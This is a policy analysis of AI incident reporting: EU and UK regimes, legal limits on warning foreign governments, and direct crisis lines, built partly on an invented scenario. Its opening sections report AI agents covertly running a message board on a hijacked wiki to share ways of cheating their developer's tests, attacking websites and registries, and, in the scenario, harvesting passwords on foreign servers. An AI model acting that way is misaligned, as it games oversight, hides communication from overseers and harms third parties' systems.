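In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits, which nobody had detected until late August. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP story, put the number of messages at about 18,000. According to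 *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), the agents were swapping tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI had set them. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm.

"Undetected" may not be quite right, because some people at OpenAI apparently already knew. Reuters broke the story on 4 September and reported that the company's leadership had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of Hugging Face. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they too had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which is narrower than denying the allegation about executives.

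OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September without saying what it had known or when. It had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already published. It had handled the Hugging Face case through its ordinary response to a security breach. OpenAI added that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

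Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took him to mean a report about the wiki, as did Nolan. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about the wiki.

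The two accounts would be consistent if Regnier meant the report on Hugging Face and some journalists linked it to the wrong case. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he mentions "an incident report" while discussing the wiki, but does not clearly say which incident it concerned. The Commission could clarify which one he meant.

The date of a report matters as much as its subject. If OpenAI reported the wiki incident in August, a foreign authority knew about the agents while the American public and Congress did not. If it reported the incident only after the Reuters story, the AI Office had learned from the press about an incident on a European website. If Euractiv is right, the company never formally reported it.

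OpenAI has a fair defence for not reporting, since a little-used website full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any row of the code's table, and so no deadline obviously applied. But thousands of agents had cooperated to get around the company's tests weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so an early report would have been a very useful warning.

### What the Commission did next

On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. It comes with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. Axios's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described it as a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Before its publication, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog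 group, had told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws.

By then outside researchers had described another case, saying that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

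In October the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

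The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it is still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers this.

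### A warning system or a supervisor's file?

According to Stanciuc's article, the Commission wanted to know in October, among other things, whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. That would be among the first questions in a crisis, but the AI Office was still asking it about three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July. Under the five-day rule, it would have had until 25 July to report this, four days after it did so publicly. Even the two-day limit for critical infrastructure is long if agents are spreading through a power company's network.

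Companies can move faster than the code requires. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The article is unsigned and its account remains unconfirmed. If it is accurate, OpenAI notified the Commission within about a day of the discovery. A brief informal notice of that kind would be far more useful in an emergency than a careful report on day five.

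It is less certain that companies will keep sending such notices. In July the Commission could not yet fine anyone, but now a company that notifies the AI Office is also notifying the body that may punish it. Regnier has warned companies that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about remedies. A supervisor needs that precision, but a company with agents loose on the internet can't offer much of it. The short first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest for American laws would help here too, if honest mistakes in it carried no penalty. GovAI proposes a trial of similar legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also proposes extending reporting to near misses and to models in training or internal use, and wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing would be the most valuable of these in a crisis, since an authority could then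 approach the right company without waiting for it to come forward.

One advantage of the EU channel is that a single report to the AI Office reaches a body that already works with 27 governments. If a company reports through Washington, the State Department may have to warn each country separately.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, these teams could spot problems without waiting for a report. But they would be foreign officials working close to unreleased models, and the US government would probably object before the companies did.

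For now, the EU regime mainly supervises companies after the event. It has produced documents, formal questions and possibly two investigations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, found at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Britain's voluntary route

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, by agreement with developers, who give it access that ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI says it has given the institute's testers versions of its models with safeguards removed and internal details of how the safeguards work. The company's 2025 memorandum of understanding with the British government is voluntary and not legally binding.

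In an emergency, this arrangement has the same strength and weakness as CAISI's agreements: the testers already know the model and its engineers, but the company can choose not to call them. A tester who does get a call also needs to know whom to contact, at any hour, in the Foreign Office or the National Cyber Security Centre. An agreement meant for emergencies would have to settle both points and say whether the company may call the British government before it has told the US government.

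The institute can also be the first to know of an incident because it happens in the institute's own tests. In July 2026 it published an account of agents that had taken unsanctioned actions during evaluations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. When a government body runs the test, it holds records that the developer may lack. If one of those agents damaged a computer in a third country, Britain would have to give the warning, and might have to explain an American company's model while doing so.

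### How many other countries have a channel

Very few governments require foreign AI developers to report incidents to them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. The leading American developers do not offer their models directly in mainland China, so in practice only the EU requirement applies to them.

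Schwab and colleagues reviewed what twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, had enacted by the end of July 2026. They searched for provisions in four areas, including the reporting of serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions had provisions in all four, so at least eleven have some text on incident reporting. But that count includes strategies and guidance, and only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

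Even binding reporting rules often don't apply to the developer. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties mostly run through channels created under older regulations, and fall on those who use or supply an AI application. For example, a bank whose AI assistant fails might have to tell its financial regulator, while the American company that trained the model has no duty to tell anyone in that country. The regulator would learn what happened to the bank, but not why, or whether the same model was failing elsewhere.

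This may change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for model providers in the sample. More reporting channels would spread warnings more widely, but a developer could face twenty different forms and deadlines during a single emergency. Governments could spare developers most of that work by accepting the same short initial notice.

### When a report comes home

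Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office will receive information relevant to American public safety and cybersecurity. The US has no federal reporting law of its own, but its government could learn from European authorities about an accident in San Francisco that a company had reported to the EU.

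The article permits sharing but does not require it, and officials would have to negotiate the agreement before an emergency. The article also refers to regulatory authorities in the other country. CAISI is not a regulator, so the two sides would need to decide who in Washington could receive a report.

News from foreign authorities already reaches the US informally. American politicians tried to work out what OpenAI had done from remarks at a press briefing in Brussels. After Regnier's statement, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about similar incidents following the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If Euractiv's account is right, the company hadn't formally told the EU about the wiki either.

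It would be more serious if a foreign authority learned first in a fast-moving emergency. Suppose Calder had told the AI Office at hour 3 that its agents were on 40 servers, and CAISI at hour 12 that they were on 63. Berlin might have passed the lower figure to Beijing before Washington sent the higher one. Chinese officials comparing the two messages could reasonably have wondered which government was hiding something, when the figures differed only because the company had reported to each at a different time. The Commission could also ask Calder to withdraw a related model from the European market, which would make the incident public while the State Department was still drafting its notice.

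A company can avoid most of this by sending its home government the same notice at the same time, as far as the laws on disclosure abroad allow. The notice would carry a timestamp and state what the company has not yet confirmed. The US government would have no veto over a report that European law requires, but the duty officer at the State Department would already know about the 40 servers when Chinese officials called to ask about them.

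## Laws that limit what a company may tell a foreign government

In the invented example, Calder left it to the State Department to warn Beijing. Suppose the company had written directly to China's Foreign Ministry at hour 3. In the message, Calder names its unreleased model, Heron, and explains that Heron's agents have installed programs on servers in China that collect passwords and spread through a flaw in a common file-transfer tool. Calder also lists the servers and advises their owners to copy the disks, disconnect the machines and change a setting to close the flaw.

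No American statute specifically forbids a company from warning a foreign government, and most of Calder's message is probably lawful. But several laws could apply to parts of it, and the files an engineer might want to attach would be harder to legally justify than the text.

### When information counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern commercial goods, software and technology that leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that a company has no obligations under the regulations if neither the item nor the activity is within their scope. The bureau and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, so a company that calls CAISI in an emergency could at least ask for someone who can answer licensing questions.

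Information can be an export too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any transmission out of the country. It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". *Key Definitions*, a Boston College guide for university researchers, lists oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits as ways this can happen. If a Calder engineer showed controlled source code to a Chinese diplomat in Washington, she would be exporting it to China.

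The same rule affects Calder's own incident team. The commercial regulations go by a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves defence articles to the State Department, whose arms-export rules count every citizenship a person has held. If Heron had a military version, that engineer might have to leave the call.

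But "technology" has a fairly narrow meaning. It covers information that someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair an item. Knowing Heron's name, or that its programs collect passwords, does not help anyone build a model. The advice to copy disks and disconnect servers is ordinary security practice.

The description of the flaw comes closer to what the regulations restrict. Since March 2022, they have controlled some tools for delivering and commanding hacking software, along with technology for developing such software. But the controls on technology exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", meaning exchanges with the people responsible for fixing a problem or coordinating the repair. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, fits that description better than the Foreign Ministry, which would only pass the message on. Calder would do well to address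 its warning to both.

The exclusion covers technology but not software. If Calder attached the tool its agents used to command the programs, so that Chinese engineers could study it, the company would probably need a licence, because the usual exception for such tools generally does not cover government recipients in China. Suppliers also often need a licence to send even ordinary technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. If the university in Hangzhou were on that list, Calder would have to be careful about sending unpublished technical instructions there.

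Export controls exempt published information and fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* describes fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Calder's internal findings about an unreleased model don't qualify, but the company could publish its warning online and send the ministry a link. This would settle most of the export questions, but it would also reveal the flaw to attackers before the owners of vulnerable machines had fixed it.

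A wilful violation of the export rules can lead to 20 years in prison, so a cautious lawyer will hesitate to approve even a message that is probably exempt. The government can also restrict a single company, as it did in June 2026 with an export control order on Anthropic.

### Government secrets and sanctions

Calder may know some things only because the government told it. If officials found the flaw during a classified test of Heron, employees with security clearances could not tell Beijing about it, however urgent the danger. The Espionage Act punishes anyone who gives a foreign government information relating to the national defence with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help another country, and a warning is meant to help the country that receives it. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the act as requiring bad faith. That would protect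 many honest engineers, but few would want to rely on that defence at trial.

Contracts can also impose secrecy on unclassified information. A long-standing clause in Defense Department contracts bars a contractor from releasing unpublished information about the work without approval, and requires it to request that approval at least ten business days ahead. A developer that sells models to the Pentagon would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

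Sanctions matter less for this message because the United States does not generally prohibit dealings with the Chinese government, but they would matter a great deal if the servers were in Iran. The sanctions laws exempt information and informational materials, but the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering material that already exists, not work done to order. A published security notice should therefore be safe to send to the Iranian government, but custom instructions for cleaning a ministry's servers might count as a prohibited service.

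### The Logan Act

In 1798 George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor, sailed to France on his own initiative to calm an undeclared naval war with the United States. The next year his political opponents, who controlled Congress, made private diplomacy a crime.

The Logan Act makes it a crime for a US citizen to correspond with a foreign government, directly or indirectly, "without authority of the United States" if the citizen intends either to influence how that government acts in a dispute or controversy with Washington, or to "defeat the measures" that the US government has taken. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

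Prosecutors have brought two indictments under the Logan Act in more than two centuries and won no convictions, according to the Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion for the attorney general. In 1803 a grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer over a newspaper article that favoured an alliance with France. The 1852 case is closer to Calder's because it involved a businessman who wrote to a foreign leader. Jonas Levy, who had a rival scheme for a route across Mexico, urged its president to reject a treaty that would have let other Americans build a railway there. Prosecutors dropped the case after the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter.

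It is doubtful that a prosecution would survive today. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) notes that the act restricts speech because of its content, so it would have to pass the courts' strictest free-speech test. In 1964 a federal judge called the terms "defeat" and "measures" vague but did not have to decide whether the act was constitutional. The Department of Justice disagreed with the judge and concluded that the act is constitutional on its face and enforceable until Congress repeals it.

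Even on the department's reading, Calder's warning probably falls outside the act because it does not concern a dispute between the two governments. In the early 1960s, the department approved private negotiations to free prisoners whom Cuba had captured at the Bay of Pigs, because Washington and Havana had no dispute over the prisoners and were not negotiating about them. Calder's warning does meet two of the act's other conditions. It is correspondence, since Calder addressed it to a ministry, whereas an open letter usually would not be. It is also meant to influence the ministry's conduct, because Calder wants China to disconnect the servers.

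That reasoning weakens as the incident goes on. In the department's view, even friendly negotiations can involve a "controversy". By hour 7 of the example, the State Department and Beijing were exchanging questions about the servers, so a private message from Calder urging Beijing to reject Washington's proposals could fall within the act. A message sent to frustrate a definite American decision to stay silent could also fall within it. A general preference in Washington for discretion is probably not concrete enough to count as a "measure".

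A company can remove doubt about whether the Logan Act forbids a communication by getting permission from the executive branch. The executive branch doesn't have to appoint anyone as a diplomat to give permission, and the law prescribes no form for it, so an email from the State Department's duty officer should be enough. In 1950 Colonial Airlines cited the act as a reason not to attend a hearing before a Canadian regulator. Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered that the act did not apply, and that the department would not have objected if the airline had asked.

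The act also allows citizens to seek redress from a foreign government for injuries caused by that government or its subjects. An American company hacked by a Chinese group could therefore complain directly to Beijing. Calder could not use this exception, because its own agents did the damage.

### The same warning from a Chinese developer

If a Chinese developer's agents reached servers in Texas and the company wanted to send the US government a similar warning, its main difficulty would be disclosing the software flaw.

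China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties the rules impose. A company that supplies hardware or software must report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within two days. Organisations that discover, collect or publish flaws may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

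The developer could therefore tell an American company about a flaw in that company's file-transfer tool. China's Foreign Ministry has stressed that the rules explicitly support telling product makers directly, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). But CAISI did not make the tool, so the developer could not send CAISI the same details until the flaw was public.

The developer might argue that this ban does not apply to it, because it does not look for flaws as a business and found this one while chasing its own agents. The rules place fewer restrictions on organisations outside that business, and only encourage them to report flaws. Few companies would rely on that distinction in an emergency. An organisation that breaks the ban can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), and officials can also suspend its business or revoke its licence.

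The rest of the message is easier to send, because the developer can name the model and say that its agents are collecting passwords without revealing a vulnerability. A careful developer could warn Washington about the behaviour at once and leave the tool's maker to deal with the flaw. Omitting the flaw would make the warning less useful, but the owners of the Texas servers could still disconnect them.

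Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there, including logs, to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It would apply if the FBI asked for the agents' logs, but it is less clear that it would apply to a request from a diplomatic office or from CAISI, which is not a law enforcement agency. The law also sets up a system for classifying data (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*), and companies need a security assessment before they export some of the data classified as "important".

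China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan around. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation of the current text, defines a state secret as a matter of national security or interest that officials have formally designated and only a limited group may know for a set period. A developer with military or government customers might hold such secrets. The revised Counter-Espionage Law also covers other documents and data bearing on national security. An employee who sends the US government an unapproved account of a dangerous Chinese model could have trouble proving that it was only a safety notice.

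China's Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025, applies to building, running and using networks in China, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It therefore covers foreign cloud providers that run networks there.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free tool that records what a computer system is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, about a flaw that let attackers take control of a system. The email included code that demonstrated the flaw. On 9 December, the engineer warned the foundation that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, and the foundation released a fix the next day.

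Alibaba told the industry ministry on 13 December, according to an official American inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). That was 19 days after the email to Apache. The two-day rule would have applied to Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j, and by that measure Alibaba reported 17 days late.

Later that month, the South China Morning Post reported, citing Chinese media, that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a threat-intelligence partner for six months because it had not reported the flaw promptly. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked Beijing about the sanction but got no answer, so it could not verify the reason. A Chinese embassy official instead read a statement praising Alibaba for finding the flaw and informing the software's maker.

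The reported sanction and the praise are compatible, because Alibaba was allowed to tell Apache and the ministry seems to have been displeased that it learned of the flaw so late. The board still feared that the episode would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws abroad. A company that wants to avoid Alibaba's trouble will tell the ministry first or at the same time, and may wait for a reaction before it tells anyone else.

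The board worried that the two-day rule, by giving the ministry early reports, could let the Chinese government exploit a flaw before anyone had fixed it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) recounts that analysts had warned about the rules before they took effect. American officials may therefore be reluctant to let a company like Calder describe an unpatched flaw to a Chinese ministry, even when Chinese servers are in danger. Calder could reduce the risk of exploitation by telling the tool's maker first and giving Beijing the protective setting without explaining how the attack works.

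Alibaba's case is weak evidence about warnings to governments, because Alibaba informed Apache, a private foundation that needed the information to repair its own software. No comparable public case shows how Beijing would treat a Chinese company that warned the US State Department.

### Cloud providers between two states

A cloud provider can face a harder problem than a developer, because two governments may give it incompatible orders about the same data.

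In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to comply with a valid demand for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are abroad.

European critics object that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities bypass European law. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the regulation may permit the transfer on other grounds. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2019 that a CLOUD Act demand was not by itself a lawful basis for a transfer. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he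 could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

Defenders of the act reply that American investigators need a judge's warrant to read emails and that several European countries claim similar powers. Since August 2026, the EU's own version, the e-evidence regulation, has let European authorities order a provider that serves the EU to produce data wherever it stores them, normally within ten days and within eight hours in emergencies.

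Calder's agents had also reached two servers in Frankfurt. If an American provider ran them, German prosecutors might give it eight hours to hand over the contents of the disks. But the US Stored Communications Act can bar a provider from giving the contents of a customer's communications to a foreign government. The act's exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury covers disclosures to American authorities but not to foreign ones. A provider can disclose the contents to a foreign government that has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, as Britain and Australia do. The EU began negotiating one in 2019.

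The provider could ask the customer for consent, or object to the German order and let a court resolve the conflict, which would take far longer than eight hours. American law places fewer limits on disclosing records that do not reveal contents, so the provider could tell Berlin which account had rented the servers and when it had connected, as long as European privacy law allowed it. That might be enough for the police to find the Chinese firm renting the servers.

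Chinese law can also stop a company from giving data to the United States. If an American provider controls data on a server in Shanghai, a US court can demand the data under the CLOUD Act, but Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids the provider to send it without Beijing's approval. A warning that lists the affected accounts but omits the contents of the disks would avoid much of this conflict, since a provider can report that a machine is infected without handing over a customer's files.

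### Forbidden, uncertain or merely risky

The table sorts the contents of a warning by legal difficulty. It assumes that the sender has no special permission.

| | From an American developer to Beijing | From a Chinese developer to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Classified information, controlled source code or attack tools | State secrets, or records stored in China if the FBI is to receive them |
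| Uncertain | Unpublished details of a flaw sent to a ministry that does not handle repairs, or a message that cuts across official talks | Undisclosed details of a flaw found by accident, or logs sent to a body outside law enforcement |
| Lawful but risky | The model's name, its behaviour and ordinary advice on stopping it | The same, if the message reveals no undisclosed flaw or secret |

Even a lawful warning can create legal risks for the company that sends it. The hospital or bank whose servers Calder's agents damaged could use the message as evidence in a lawsuit. A customer might accuse the company of breaking a promise of confidentiality, and investors might sue if its first estimate of the damage turned out to be wrong. A Chinese company would also have to consider what happened to Alibaba. Calder's lawyers would probably, and rightly, worry more about these risks than about the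 Logan Act.

### What a safe harbour would have to say

A safe harbour protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. The exclusion for cyber incident response in the export regulations is a small safe harbour. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents contains another, which shields companies from liability for the reports they must make to the US government. Neither was designed for a developer that wants to warn a foreign ministry about its own model.

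A safe harbour for such warnings should apply when a company reasonably believes that its model is causing serious harm in another country, or soon will, and that waiting for ordinary approval would make the harm worse. If it required certainty, it would protect almost no one in the first hours of a crisis. It should also cover honest mistakes if the company corrects them promptly.

The rule could permit much the same contents as Calder's message: the model's name, what it is doing, which systems it has reached, and how to stop it. It would exclude model weights, source code, classified information and customers' messages. For an unpatched flaw, it would allow protective instructions but not a working attack. The company would have to write to a contact point that the receiving government had named in advance, so that nobody could claim an emergency as a pretext for briefing a friendly official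 or a business partner.

As with a report to the EU, the company should send its home government the same message at the same time, but here the rule would protect the company only if it did so. This condition resembles a scholar's 1966 proposal, mentioned by the Congressional Research Service, to replace the Logan Act's ban with a duty to register, so that citizens would disclose their contacts with foreign governments instead of avoiding them. The rule would also have to specify whether an official could stop a message before it was sent, and what the company should do if it could not reach one.

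The administration could do much of this without Congress. The Commerce Department could write an export exception, the Treasury could issue a general licence under the sanctions rules, and the State Department could give standing permission that would settle the Logan Act question. Only Congress could extend the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act to foreign governments or give companies broad protection from lawsuits.

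An American rule would not help a Chinese developer. Beijing would need to let the developer send CAISI instructions for protecting against an undisclosed flaw, perhaps on condition that it told the industry ministry at the same time. Otherwise, a Chinese company might be able to tell Washington only which servers to unplug, even though Calder could tell Beijing which setting to change under the American rule.

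## Whether companies should have direct lines to a rival government

A safe harbour would let Calder warn the Chinese government without fear of prosecution. The US government might still prefer that no one at Calder speak to Chinese officials, and those officials might not want to hear from the company.

The heads of the leading American developers do not seem to have asked for a direct line to a rival government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, then give governments ways to verify each other's promises, and then build a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg does not mention either of them asking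 for a company line to a foreign government.

### From an engineer on call to a line of one's own

In the invented example, Beijing waited two hours for answers to its engineers' questions because each question had to pass through several offices before it reached Calder. Governments could get such questions to Calder faster in several ways, some much bolder than others.

The most cautious option is to keep Calder's experts on call behind the government's line. A State Department officer would talk to Beijing while consulting a Calder engineer on another phone, and the engineer would have no direct contact with Beijing. Most of the published support is for something like this. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on years as an American diplomat to argue that governments should use the expertise of companies, scientists and technical bodies but keep the authority to decide.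 The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks a powerful Chinese delegate would help the AI talks only if both sides also brought "lab-level expertise into the room". Both were mainly discussing scheduled talks, but the need for expertise is greater in an emergency.

In a three-way call, Calder's engineer would speak to the Chinese engineers directly while an American official listened and could interrupt. Air accident investigators already work with manufacturers in roughly this way. Godek and Elmgren come closest to proposing this for AI. They would seat industry representatives in the subgroups of a standing US–China dialogue, but in their summary they don't put a company on a live call.

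A technical contact would go further. Calder would give China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, a phone number answered at all hours, and either side could use the line without waiting for an American official to join. The two governments would agree beforehand on what could be discussed, such as which servers the agents reached and how to stop them, and the US government would get a copy of every exchange. Software companies already publish addresses where anyone in the world can report a security flaw. No one appears to have argued in print for extending this practice to contact between a frontier AI developer and a rival government.

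Calder could also contact a Chinese company, such as the cloud provider that owns the infected servers. The closest published idea is in *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short memo which proposes that developers from both countries review incident reports in a joint working group. Governments would exchange the reports through existing secure contacts within 48 hours of an incident. The threshold for reporting is low, at $200,000 in losses or an hour's disruption to critical infrastructure. The memo includes developers for fairness and oversight, so they would review incidents afterward but wouldn't be emergency contacts.

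With an independent line, Calder would decide for itself when to call Beijing and what to say, and Washington might find out afterwards. Nobody seems to have defended this in print, but that is only weak evidence against the idea, because people who write about crisis channels are mostly trying to persuade officials, and few officials would want to hear it. However, several of the usual arguments for involving companies would support an independent line if followed to their conclusions.

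### Speed, and Microsoft's warning to Ukraine

A few hours before Russian tanks entered Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft's threat intelligence staff near Seattle found new data-wiping malware that seemed to be aimed at Ukrainian ministries and banks. They named it FoxBlade and notified Ukraine's top cyberdefence authority. Within three hours, Microsoft had updated its antivirus software to block it. Then Tom Burt, a senior executive, contacted Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies. OODA Loop's *As Tanks Rolled Into Ukraine, So Did Malware* (2022), an extract from a newspaper account, gives this order of events.

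Microsoft's own post, *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*, also says that the company advised the Ukrainian government immediately, and adds that this included technical advice on stopping the malware. Neuberger then asked Microsoft to share its findings with the Baltic countries, Poland and other European nations. According to insideHPC, she was worried that the malware would spread beyond Ukraine and damage NATO forces or western European banks. Li (2022), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that the White House introduced Microsoft's staff to those countries' cyber defence officials that night.

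Microsoft used a direct line and a government's introductions on the same evening. It could reach Kyiv at once because the Ukrainian government was already a customer. Elsewhere, Microsoft found White House introductions useful even though it is one of the world's largest companies. A frontier AI developer with no customers in mainland China would start with much weaker contacts there.

Microsoft's warning to Ukraine about FoxBlade shows why speed matters, but it is a poor model for a call to a rival. The United States wanted Ukraine to have the warning, and Microsoft had little to hide because Russia had made the malware. Calder would be telling Beijing that Calder's own agents had done the damage. Chinese officials would immediately wonder whether Calder had sent them deliberately, a suspicion Ukrainian officials had no reason to hold about Microsoft.

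Microsoft's help to Ukraine may also make it harder for American companies to appear neutral. The company wrote in its post that it was "a company and not a government or a country", but it also described constant coordination with Ukraine, the EU, NATO and the US government. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* later said that the company's staff in Redmond were among the first people to see the attack that opened the war. The newspaper account that insideHPC quotes compared Microsoft's role to that of Ford, which built tanks in the Second World War. Microsoft had good reasons to help a country under attack, but a Chinese official who read that comparison might not see the next American company that called as a neutral source of facts.

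In the invented example, a direct line could have warned Beijing about three hours earlier. Calder knew by hour 3 where its agents had gone, but Washington's notice didn't reach Beijing until hour 6, which gave the agents three more hours to collect passwords. However, a message sent at the start of hour 3 would have counted six Chinese servers, two of which turned out to be in Frankfurt. That mistake would have been harmless, and most people with an infected server would accept it in return for an earlier warning. In a worse case, Calder might have named the wrong network as the source of an attack. Beijing's later two-hour wait for answers would have been easier to shorten, because a three-way call would have removed most of the delay with an American official still present.

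Messages also stay more accurate when fewer people relay them. A Calder engineer on the line would have noticed that "no sign so far" had become "no person directed the agents". But companies don't always have the facts. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, which planted propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its stories about a third of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors identified the network, which did not show up in the developers' own system records, so an engineer from one of the developers could have said little about who was behind it.

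A direct line could also take engineers away from the repair. In the example, the only two engineers who could answer Beijing's questions were also the ones tracing the other servers. A company that promised to staff a line would need a duty engineer who knew the systems but had no part in the repair.

### When politics closes the official lines

Governments sometimes stop answering each other on purpose. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese army ignored a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin during the balloon incident of 2023. The military telephone link had also gone unused in 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Elmgren and Koh note that Beijing did not formally suspend the link. But China cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation for the visit, which left the link effectively unusable.

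The best argument for a contact outside the diplomatic chain is probably that it could still be used when a leader is refusing to talk as a show of anger. Answering the hotline would weaken the protest, but a technician at CNCERT could take a call from a technician at Calder without anyone in Beijing appearing to give way.

Trivium China's *Subbing in industry* (2024) asked whether companies and experts could succeed where governments had not, after the Financial Times revealed two private meetings in Geneva. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and ways to encourage investment in safety research, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. One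 person involved argued that international safety standards would be impossible unless this group agreed, and that others would follow if it did.

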